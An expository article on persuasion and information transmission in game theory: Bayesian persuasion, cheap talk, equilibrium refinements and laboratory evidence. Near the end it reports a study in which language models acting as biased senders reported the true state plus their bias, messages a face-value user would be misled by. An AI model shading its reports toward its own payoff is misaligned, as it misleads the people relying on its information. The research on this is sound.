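# Persuasion in Games: How Messages Change Beliefs, Payoffs and Equilibria among Interacting Agents

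## Games in which a message can change what a player should do

In game theory, persuasion means supplying information so that another player chooses a different action. A game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as her own. The *sender* supplies the information, and the *receiver* acts on it. In the basic models, the sender can change only what the receiver believes; he does not pay her, threaten her or alter her tastes. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, list advertising, courts, lobbying, financial disclosure and political campaigns among the activities in which persuasion matters.

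The subject grew out of work on signalling. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, traces signalling to Michael Spence's model of workers who use education to show employers their ability, and to Amotz Zahavi's account of animals that show their fitness through handicaps such as oversized antlers. In the early 1980s Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied senders whose talk costs nothing, while Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can hide facts but cannot falsify them. Kamenica and Gentzkow later studied a sender who decides in advance what the receiver will see. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that such a sender can gain even when everyone is fully rational and understands how the information came about. For example, a school may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, and Google can reduce congestion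 by giving drivers noisy information about traffic.

### The judge and the prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example is a court case in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Whether the defendant is guilty is the *state*, meaning the fact that affects payoffs and that at least one player does not know. Before any evidence arrives, the prosecutor and the judge both put the probability of guilt at 0.3, which is their *prior*.

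A payoff is a number that records how much a player values an outcome. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

| | Defendant is guilty | Defendant is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge convicts | Judge 1, prosecutor 1 | Judge 0, prosecutor 1 |
| Judge acquits | Judge 0, prosecutor 0 | Judge 1, prosecutor 0 |

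The judge does not know the state, so she compares *expected payoffs*, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If she believes the defendant is guilty with probability p, convicting gives her p and acquitting gives her 1 − p. Her *best response* to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief, so she convicts when p is above 0.5 and acquits when it is below. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers, which guarantees that he has a best investigation.

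A threshold of 0.5 is low for a criminal court. It follows from treating the two possible errors as equally bad, but the method also works with other thresholds. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, use a version of the same game in which the receiver loses q by wrongly taking the action the sender wants and 1 − q by wrongly refusing it. She then takes the action only if she believes the probability that it is right is at least q, which they call the persuasion threshold. A judge who thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times worse than freeing a guilty one has a q of 0.9.

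### Updating a belief, and when the verdict moves

Suppose a laboratory compares a fibre from the crime scene with the defendant's coat. It reports a match with probability 0.7 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent. A rule like this, which gives the probability of each message in each state, is an *information structure*. The prosecutor can set one up without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, compare him to a doctor who orders a diagnostic test without knowing the patient's condition, since only the result has to depend on the state.

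Take 1,000 defendants like this one. Of the 300 who are guilty, 210 produce a match, and so do 70 of the 700 who are innocent. That makes 280 matches, three quarters of them from guilty defendants. *Bayes' rule* is this calculation written with probabilities:

Pr(guilty | match) = Pr(match | guilty) × Pr(guilty) / Pr(match) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

The result, 0.75, is the judge's *posterior*, her probability of guilt after the message. It is above 0.5, so she should now convict a defendant she would have acquitted before the message. If the laboratory reports no match, the same rule gives 0.09 / 0.72, or 0.125, and she acquits with more confidence than before. The test raises her share of correct verdicts from 70 percent, which she would get by acquitting everyone, to 84 percent, since she is now right about 210 guilty and 630 innocent defendants in every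 1,000.

An informative message does not always change what a player should do. Suppose a witness picks out the defendant with probability 0.6 if he is guilty and 0.4 if he is innocent. An identification raises the judge's belief in his guilt from 0.3 to 0.18 / 0.46, about 0.39, and she still acquits. If this witness is her only evidence, the testimony is worth nothing to her, because she would have acquitted anyway. The prior odds are 3 to 7 against guilt, so a message must be at least 7/3 times as probable from a guilty defendant as from an innocent one to bring her to even odds. This ratio is 7 for the fibre match but only 1.5 for the witness.

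Two extreme investigations serve as benchmarks for the prosecutor's other options. If the judge receives no information, her belief stays at 0.3 and she never convicts. The prosecutor's expected payoff is 0 and the judge's is 0.7. Under *full revelation*, the judge learns the state exactly and convicts the guilty and nobody else. The conviction rate is 30 percent, the prosecutor's expected payoff is 0.3, and the judge's is 1. Full revelation is best for the judge, but the prosecutor can do better with an investigation that reveals only part of the truth.

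### Why the average belief cannot move

There is a limit on what any investigation can do to a judge who follows Bayes' rule. Multiply each posterior by the probability of the message that produces it, and add up over all messages m:

Σ Pr(m) × Pr(guilty | m) = Σ Pr(guilty and m)

= Pr(guilty), because exactly one message arrives.

So the posteriors average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property *Bayes plausible*. The fibre test's posteriors are Bayes plausible, since 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.125 = 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.3. Those under full revelation are too, since the judge becomes certain of guilt with probability 0.3 and certain of innocence with probability 0.7.

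The prosecutor therefore cannot find an investigation that makes the judge more confident of guilt on average. Any message that would raise her belief has to be balanced by another that would lower it, and if a missing match would not lower her belief, then a match could not have raised it. (A receiver who updates in some other way is not bound by this equation.)

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, which is the more useful half for a sender. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior is one that some information structure can produce, so Bayes plausibility is the *only* restriction that a Bayesian receiver imposes. They give the recipe as well. To make a message lead to a chosen posterior, set its probability in each state equal to

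(posterior probability of that state × overall probability of the message) / prior probability of that state

For the match this gives 0.75 × 0.28 / 0.3 = 0.7 when the defendant is guilty and 0.25 × 0.28 / 0.7 = 0.1 when he is innocent, the numbers the laboratory started with. A sender can thus work backwards from the beliefs he wants to create. He can choose how those beliefs are spread around their average, but he can't change the average. Because the verdict changes at 0.5, two spreads with the same average can produce very different numbers of convictions.

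### Equilibrium when the message is itself a choice

The laboratory's error rates are determined by its fibres and microscopes, but a prosecutor who already knows the truth and simply talks has no fixed error rates. If he says "guilty" only when the defendant is guilty, the word raises the judge's belief in guilt to 1. If he says it in both states, the word is equally likely in each, so by Bayes' rule her belief stays at 0.3. The judge hears the word but does not see his plan, so she has to work out what a prosecutor with his interests would do, while he has to work out how she will interpret what he says.

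Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium. A *strategy* is a complete plan. The prosecutor's strategy specifies what to say in each state, and the judge's specifies which verdict to give after each possible message. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

Nash equilibrium allows the receiver to plan an absurd reply to a message the sender never uses. Such a message has probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe after it, and she never has to give the reply, so planning it doesn't lower her payoff. Suppose the judge had a third option, to walk out of the trial, which both she and the prosecutor would find worse than any verdict. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the prosecutor stays silent because she would walk out if he spoke.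 The threat works only because he never speaks, so she never has to carry it out.

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* closes the gap by including beliefs in the definition. It requires that

- each player's strategy is a best response at every point where that player has to act, given the player's beliefs there;
- beliefs follow Bayes' rule, applied to the strategies actually in use, wherever a message has positive probability;
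- the receiver also holds some belief after each unused message, and replies to it with an action that is best under that belief.

No belief makes walking out the judge's best action, so the silent equilibrium that depends on the judge walking out disappears. The definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium still puts few limits on what a player may believe after an unused message, so many games keep several equilibria. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, warn against reading too much into the word "equilibrium". Calling a set of strategies a perfect Bayesian equilibrium means that it meets certain technical conditions, which often, but not always, make it a reasonable guess about behaviour.

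### What a message can change, and when it changes nothing

The judge's problem is a hidden fact. Farrell and Rabin have a similar example from hiring, in which a firm called Rayco must choose between two jobs for a worker, Sally, whose ability is high or low with equal probability. Rayco earns 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and 0 from a mismatch. At even odds the demanding job is worth 0.5 to the firm and the undemanding one 1.5, so without further information Sally gets the undemanding job. If she says that her ability is high and Rayco believes her, the figures become 1 and 0, and the firm switches. (Sally too is better off in the job that suits her, so Rayco has good reason to believe her.)

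In other games, the players know every relevant fact about the world but not each other's plans. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, a player gets −2 at the station and 0 anywhere else. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2" and Roberto believes her, his best response is to go there too. Unlike Sally, whose ability is already settled when she speaks, Susan can still change her mind, so Roberto also has to judge whether she will do what she says.

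A message with several receivers can change what each receiver believes about both the facts and the other receivers' actions. For example, a depositor who reads a public report on a bank's solvency learns something about the bank and about what other depositors who read the report are likely to do.

In either case the message matters only if the receiver would act differently under different beliefs. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition. Farrell and Rabin present it as a joint project in which Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort. Both get 7 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If they differ, the one who chooses low gets 8 and the other gets 5. Let p be Roberto's probability that Susan will choose high effort. High effort gives him 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p, and low effort gives him 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p. Low effort is better by 1 for every value of p, so Roberto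 should choose it whatever Susan promises and whether or not he believes her. Game theorists call such an action *dominant*. Similarly, the prosecutor could not influence a judge who earned 1 for every acquittal, deserved or not.

The argument assumes that the payoffs capture everything the players care about. Farrell and Rabin cite experiments in which people facing moderate stakes behave as if they want to cooperate whenever the other player does. For such people, the 7 and the 8 are incomplete, low effort is no longer dominant, and a promise may change what they should do.

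### Four kinds of message

How much a receiver should believe a message depends on what the sender would have to do or risk to mislead her. Sobel illustrates the range with a doctor's framed diploma, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend. The doctor faces heavy penalties for misrepresenting her credentials, but she doesn't have to display all of them. The endorsement costs the manufacturer money and may hurt the celebrity's reputation if the product works badly. Leaving a phone message takes little effort, and nothing forces its content to match what the friend knows.

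| Kind of message | Who can lie | Price of a lie | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free (*cheap talk*) | Any sender, in any state | None | The prosecutor asserts that the defendant is guilty |
| Committed | Nobody, once the sender has fixed the information structure, though it may be a vague one | No lie is available | The prosecutor orders a test and must report whatever it finds |
| Provable | Nobody, though the sender may keep quiet | No lie is available | The prosecutor shows a genuine document, or leaves it in the drawer |
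| Costly | Any sender willing to pay | Depends on the true state or on the size of the lie | The prosecutor makes a claim that will bring him a penalty if it proves false |

"Lie" is a slightly loose word in the last row. In Spence's model, a low-ability worker who gets a degree says nothing untrue, but he sends the message that employers associate with high ability, and the degree costs him more than it would cost an able worker. In a later model by Navin Kartik, the sender makes literal reports and bears a cost when they are far from the truth.

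The committed sender differs from the other three in timing. Bergemann and Morris stress that he fixes his rule before the state is realised, whereas in cheap talk and signalling the informed player picks a message after learning the state. The prosecutor may well regret having ordered the test once he sees the result, but he must still report it.

The differences between the rows are matters of degree. Sobel treats provable messages as the limit of costly ones, where some messages are so costly that the sender can never use them. Fréchette and colleagues vary commitment continuously. In their game, the sender announces an information structure, then learns the state and may privately revise the structure. The receiver's message comes from the original structure with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise. When ρ is 0, the game is cheap talk if the sender can misreport the state,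 and provable disclosure if she can only conceal it. When ρ is 1 and the sender can misreport, the game is Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor problem.

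## Messages that cost nothing and bind no one

Suppose the prosecutor has no laboratory. He knows whether the defendant is guilty, can tell the judge anything, and can lie without penalty. The prior and the payoffs are the same as before.

Suppose the judge would convict more often after hearing "he did it" than after anything else the prosecutor could say. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so he says "he did it" in both states. The judge then learns nothing from the statement, her belief stays at 0.3, and she acquits. So any two statements that the prosecutor uses in equilibrium must lead to conviction equally often.

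That common rate can't be above zero either. Her posteriors average to 0.3, so at least one statement leaves her belief at 0.3 or lower, and after that statement she certainly acquits. Since all the statements he uses have the same conviction rate, she acquits after every one of them. The prosecutor gets 0 and the judge gets 0.7, just as if he had kept quiet. (His words may still carry a little information. If he says "he did it" slightly more often when it is true, her belief might rise to 0.4, but she acquits anyway, so he has no reason to stop.)

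The prosecutor and the judge would both prefer full revelation, which gives the prosecutor 0.3 and the judge 1. But if the judge believed his accusations, the prosecutor would accuse every innocent defendant too, and the judge would convict them. Most advisers fall between the prosecutor and Sally, the worker in Farrell and Rabin's example whose interests matched the firm's.

### When interests overlap

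Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such an adviser can communicate. In the standard example of their model, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It might be the budget that a department needs, which the head of the department knows and the finance director does not. The sender observes ω and sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses an action a, also a number between 0 and 1. Their payoffs are

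receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The receiver wants the action to match the state. The sender wants the action to exceed the state by b, his *bias*. When b is 0, their interests coincide and the sender can report the state truthfully.

A sender with any positive bias will not fully reveal the state. If the receiver took each report at face value, a sender in state 0.5 with a bias of 0.04 would report 0.54 and get exactly what he wanted. If she expected this and subtracted 0.04 from every report, he would do better by reporting 0.58. However she decodes his messages, if they reveal the state exactly, he prefers to send the message for a slightly higher state.

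The sender can still communicate roughly where the state lies. Between any two actions that his messages might produce, he prefers the one closer to ω + b, so he prefers the higher action above some threshold state and the lower one below it. The states in which he sends a given message therefore form an interval, and the receiver learns from the message only that the state is in that interval. With squared losses, the receiver's best action is the average state in the interval, which is its midpoint.

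The boundaries between intervals have to be in the right places. Let t be the boundary between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length ℓ′. The lower message produces the action t − ℓ/2 and the upper one produces t + ℓ′/2. In state t the sender must be indifferent between them. If he strictly preferred the upper action, he would also prefer it in states just below t, where he is supposed to send the lower message. He is indifferent when his ideal action, t + b, is halfway between the two:

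t + b = ½(t − ℓ/2) + ½(t + ℓ′/2) = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4

ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so the sender's high claims are vaguer than his low ones. This vagueness keeps him from exaggerating. If the true state is just below a boundary and he claims it is above, the receiver takes an action well above the one the sender wants.

The intervals must also fit between 0 and 1. If there are N of them and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to

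Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The first length is positive only if N(N − 1) is less than 1/(2b), which sets the maximum number of intervals.

For b = 0.04, 1/(2b) is 12.5, so four intervals are possible (4 × 3 = 12) but five are not (5 × 4 = 20). The first interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later one is 0.16 longer than the one before, which gives lengths of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The cuts are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the receiver's actions are 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. At the cut of 0.18, for example, the sender's ideal action is 0.22, which is halfway between 0.095 and 0.345.

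For b = 0.12, 1/(2b) is about 4.2, so at most two intervals fit. The first has length 0.26 and the second 0.74, and the receiver chooses 0.13 or 0.63. Once b reaches 0.25, two intervals no longer fit, and no message can affect what she does.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general payoffs and priors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

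### Babbling and the choice among equilibria

When b = 0.04, there are also equilibria with three intervals, with two, and with a single interval that covers every state. In the single-interval equilibrium, known as *babbling*, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, because the sender has no reason to make his messages depend on the state if the receiver ignores them, and she has no reason to act on them if they don't depend on the state.

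The formulas above give all four equilibria, with each player's average loss. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, so smaller is better.

| Intervals (b = 0.04) | Cuts | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | None | 0.0833 | 0.0849 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0224 | 0.0240 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 0.0135 | 0.0151 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |

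The sender's loss is always the receiver's loss plus b², here 0.0016. The reason is that the receiver's errors average to zero within each interval, so the sender cannot raise her action on average, just as the prosecutor cannot raise the judge's average belief. He pays for her errors as she does, and he pays b² on top. Full revelation would cost him only 0.0016 and her nothing, so both would like him to be able to tell the truth credibly. (A receiver who can consult several experts may learn more by playing them off against each other.)

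Many applications assume that players will use the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel's reason for this was that, under some further assumptions, both players prefer it to every other equilibrium before the sender observes the state. After observing the state, the sender may prefer a different equilibrium. For example, when the state is 0.46, a sender with b = 0.04 wants the action 0.50. He gets that action under babbling, but gets 0.345 in the four-interval equilibrium. An agreement to use the most informative equilibrium therefore has to hold even in states where the sender would prefer that the receiver ignore him.

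Game theorists have also tried to rule out babbling with stricter definitions of equilibrium, known as refinements. Most of these restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that the sender never uses. They do little to rule out babbling because a babbling sender can choose randomly among all the messages, leaving none unused.

Refinements rule out more equilibria when the sender can take a costly action as well as talk. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, the sender can also publicly destroy some of his own money. Standard refinements still rule out little, but a stronger one leaves only the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium as the amount he can burn shrinks to zero. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) instead lets the sender send a second message on which misreporting is costly. As that cost becomes small, the most informative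 equilibrium survives, while babbling survives only if it is the only equilibrium. These results are a reason to expect informative talk when lying is slightly costly, but they don't show that players will reach it when talk is completely free.

### Senders who want the same thing in every state

The prosecutor wants the same thing whatever the state, unlike a Crawford-Sobel sender. Salespeople, candidates and lawyers are often in the same position. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) showed that such a sender can often be believed when the receiver has more than two options, even though the prosecutor in the court case cannot.

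In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which it is. The lawmaker passes a reform if he is more than 75 percent sure it is the good one, and at exactly 75 percent he is indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo. The think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo, regardless of which reform is good. Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo, so the think tank gets 0.

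If the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. The think tank can solve this by making that recommendation less informative. Suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, and a third of the time when reform 1 is good. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation of reform 2 is right with probability ½ / (½ + ⅙) = ¾. That leaves the lawmaker indifferent between reform 2 and the status quo, so he is willing to choose each half the time. Recommending reform 2 now gives the think tank an expected payoff of ½ × 2 = 1. Recommending reform 1 also gives it 1, because the lawmaker is certain that reform 1 is good and passes it. The think tank therefore has no reason to deviate, and it gets 1 instead of 0.

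The think tank is willing to recommend reform 1 only because the lawmaker doesn't always pass reform 2 at 75 percent. If he did, these same recommendations would give the think tank an average payoff of 5/3. A think tank that had committed to its recommendation rule in advance could get that payoff.

Call a payoff *securable* if some information structure gives the sender at least that much after every message. Lipnowski and Ravid show in general that a payoff above what a sender of this kind gets with no information is possible in equilibrium if and only if it is securable. The think tank can secure 1, since revealing the truth gives it 1 or 2. The prosecutor can secure only 0, because under any information structure some message leaves the judge's belief at 0.3 or below.

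They also show the result on a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. A committed sender can join any two points on the graph with a straight line and get the payoff on that line at the prior. A sender who can't commit can join only points of equal height, since he would never send a message that gave him a lower payoff than another. His best payoff at each prior is given by the *quasiconcave envelope* of the graph, which is the lowest curve on or above it that never dips, between two beliefs, below the lower of its values at those beliefs. The prosecutor's graph is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. It never falls as the belief rises, so it is its own envelope, and talk gains him nothing at any prior.

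Two of Lipnowski and Ravid's other examples show where such credible advice might occur. A seller who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer chooses can credibly say which one is best for the buyer. A broker who earns a fee on every trade can credibly tell an investor whether to hold more or less of an asset. In their model, the two recommendations lead to a purchase and a sale of equal size, so the broker has no reason to lie about the direction. The broker's advice does not depend on his fee, so a lower fee makes the investor better off.

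A serious weakness of these equilibria is that they depend on the sender being exactly indifferent between his messages. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, added small, private, random quirks to the sender's preferences and found that persuasion is generically impossible when those preferences are statistically independent of the receiver's. If the think tank likes reform 2 a little more than the lawmaker supposes, it always recommends reform 2, and if it likes reform 2 a little less, it always recommends reform 1. The recommendation then depends only on the think tank's taste, so the lawmaker learns nothing about which reform is good. Crawford and Sobel's equilibria don't have this problem, because their sender is indifferent only in the boundary states.

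### People reveal more than the theory allows

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; journal version Cai and Wang, 2006) is the most direct laboratory test of Crawford and Sobel's model. The subjects were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer paired them anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a state drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender named one or more of these numbers. If the sender named several, the computer passed on one of them at random. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. No two subjects played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

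Receivers earned 110 points minus a penalty that grew with the distance between the action and the state. Senders faced the same penalty, except that it depended on the action's distance from the state plus a bias d. Cai and Wang chose four values of d for which the most informative equilibrium ranges from full revelation to babbling. They measured communication by the correlation between the state and the message, and trust by the correlation between the message and the action.

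| Bias d | States grouped in the most informative equilibrium | State and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | State and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Each state separate | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 1; 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
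| 4 | All together (babbling) | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, every correlation fell as the bias grew. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than it allows. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*. It is clearest at a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium and every correlation should be zero.

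At that bias, many senders seem to have simply added 4 to the state. Senders chose the message 9 in 332 of 580 rounds, and the message 5 came from state 1 more often than from state 5. Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. After a 9, the average state was about 6.0 and the average action was 6.6.

Cai and Wang tested several explanations for overcommunication. One was deference to experts, so they ran a session in which the sender's own information was sometimes wrong. Overcommunication continued much as before. Another was inexperience, but 32 subjects who played 31 rounds at a bias of 4 showed no trend towards equilibrium.

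A model in which people differ in how far ahead they think fits the data better. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe whatever they hear. A more sophisticated sender names his ideal action, hoping the receiver will believe him, and a more sophisticated receiver subtracts the bias from the message. Cai and Wang could place about three quarters of their subjects in categories like these. Random pairing of such people also helps to explain why average payoffs were surprisingly close to the equilibrium prediction even though behaviour was not. At a bias of 4, senders earned an average of 36.9 points against a predicted 29.5, and receivers earned 65.8 against 71.6, so the senders' gains and the receivers' losses nearly cancelled.

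Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, write that 25 years of experimental evidence support the prediction that people transmit less information as their interests diverge, but give little or no support to the prediction that senders reveal only which interval the state lies in. Human senders tend to exaggerate by reporting the state plus some amount.

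### Language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave the sender's role to large language models. Each prompt contained the state to six decimal places, the bias, the sender's objective and an instruction to write one short message. Each game lasted one round, and the models, unlike the reinforcement learners in some earlier simulations, had no training inside the game.

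The experiment began with four models and 12,000 calls, under a design fixed in advance. The researchers then added further treatments and four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, for a total of eight models and 39,569 calls. The biases ranged from 0 to 0.12. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, some stressed honesty and some did neither.

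They scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The average model scores below exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its calls.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
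| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages revealed the state almost completely at every bias. They typically gave a single number, the state plus the bias, which is roughly what many human senders do. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoff made almost no difference.

The messages are informative, because anyone who knows the sender's bias can subtract it, but they are not strictly truthful. The reported number is too high, and a user who took it at face value would choose exactly the action the sender wanted.

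The researchers also tested whether the models could have played the equilibrium. In one treatment they told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries fall. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20 to 64 percent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never named a correct interval.

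The reasoning models may have recalled the answer rather than derived it, since the formula is standard and very probably in their training data. As a check, the researchers gave the models an interval count too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored that count and stated the true intervals in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2 percent.

An error in the analysis nearly hid these results. The original program for interpreting messages took the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and fitted both on one scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated one of the seven correct intervals in 80 percent of its messages, but the program classed it as a sender with only two intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected the program and also checked the text of each message against the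 true intervals. The percentages above come from that check and don't depend on either version of the program.

The main caveat is that the models revealed the state in a setting where doing so also gave them a higher payoff. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure that learned from each model's own messages what state they implied. When a model always added 0.12, the procedure learned to subtract 0.12. A sender facing such a receiver is in much the same position as one who has committed to a known rule, and being vague doesn't raise his payoff. At a bias of 0.04, the sender's average loss is 0.0016 under full revelation and 0.0148 in the four-interval equilibrium. Telling the models the number of intervals increased their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness gave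 them a higher payoff.

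## Senders who commit in advance to what they will reveal

Now the prosecutor has a laboratory and must by law report whatever it finds. He chooses the test before anyone knows the result, and the judge sees which test he chose. He can no longer lie, but he can choose a test that makes the kinds of mistakes he wants.

The fibre test from the court case gets him a conviction 28 percent of the time, and he can improve on it in two ways. It misses 90 of the 300 guilty defendants in every 1,000. A match also raises the judge's belief to 0.75 when 0.5 would be enough, so he could let more innocent defendants match without losing a conviction. The solution that Kamenica and Gentzkow give does both. The investigation ends in one of two reports, g for "guilty" or i for "innocent". A guilty defendant always gets g, and an innocent one gets g with probability x. After g, the judge convicts if

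0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 0.5, which holds when x ≤ 3/7

The prosecutor sets x at 3/7, so 300 of the 700 innocent defendants get g, as do all 300 guilty ones. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

| Investigation (per 1,000 defendants) | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Judge's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
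| None | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0.70 |
| Fibre test | 280 | 70 | 90 | 0.84 |
| Full revelation | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Prosecutor's best | 600 | 300 | 0 | 0.70 |

No other investigation gives the prosecutor a higher chance of conviction. If the judge convicts with probability P, and only when her belief that the defendant is guilty is at least 0.5, her average belief is at least 0.5P. That average must equal her prior of 0.3, so P can't exceed 0.6.

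The judge's payoff is the same as if she acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. She acquits after i and is indifferent between acquitting and convicting after g, so she would lose nothing by acquitting after every report, which is what she does when there is no investigation. The prosecutor therefore gets the whole benefit of the evidence. Even a little further information after g would raise the judge's payoff, but she has no way to get any in this game.

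The solution also depends on the judge convicting when she is indifferent. This hardly matters here, because a prosecutor who sets x slightly below 3/7 makes her strictly prefer conviction and loses almost nothing. It does matter in an example from *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024). The prior is 0.25, and the judge can sentence a convicted defendant to life in prison or to death, which she regards as equally just. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from an execution. The usual solution gives him 0.5 if she chooses life and −0.5 if she chooses death, and no evidence about guilt can make her strictly prefer one sentence to the other. If he expects her to choose death, he does best to reveal nothing. Such cases are rare, since Lipnowski and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, for almost all receiver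 payoffs, the committed sender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

### Reading the answer off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow search through posteriors rather than tests, because tests can have any number of results and any error rates and so seem too varied to search directly. They can do this because Bayes plausibility is the only restriction on the posteriors. The method has three steps.

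1. For each belief the receiver might hold, find her best action and the sender's expected payoff from it. Plot that payoff against the belief.
2. Choose posteriors that average to the prior. With two posteriors, the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining their two points on the graph.
3. Find the choice that gives the greatest height, and turn those posteriors back into a test with the recipe given earlier.

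Repeating this for every prior traces out the *concave closure* of the graph, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. A curve is concave if no straight line between two of its points rises above the curve.

The prosecutor's graph jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. Its concave closure therefore rises in a straight line from the origin to (0.5, 1), with height 2p at belief p, and is flat at 1 after that. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The posteriors are the beliefs at the ends of the sloping line, 0 and 0.5, and they must have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 to average to 0.3. The recipe then gives the probability of g as 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for a guilty defendant and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for an innocent one.

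The same reasoning applies to the think tank from the last section. Plotted against the belief that reform 2 is good, its payoff is 1 for beliefs up to 0.25, 0 between 0.25 and 0.75, and 2 from 0.75 up. The line from (0, 1) to (0.75, 2) has height 5/3 at the prior of 0.5, which is the payoff found earlier for a think tank with commitment.

The sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two reports both lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor can merge them into one report that reads "convict". Conviction was the judge's best response to each report, so it is also her best response to the merged one. Every optimal test is therefore equivalent to one that recommends an action and satisfies *obedience*, which means that a player told to take an action finds it best to do so.

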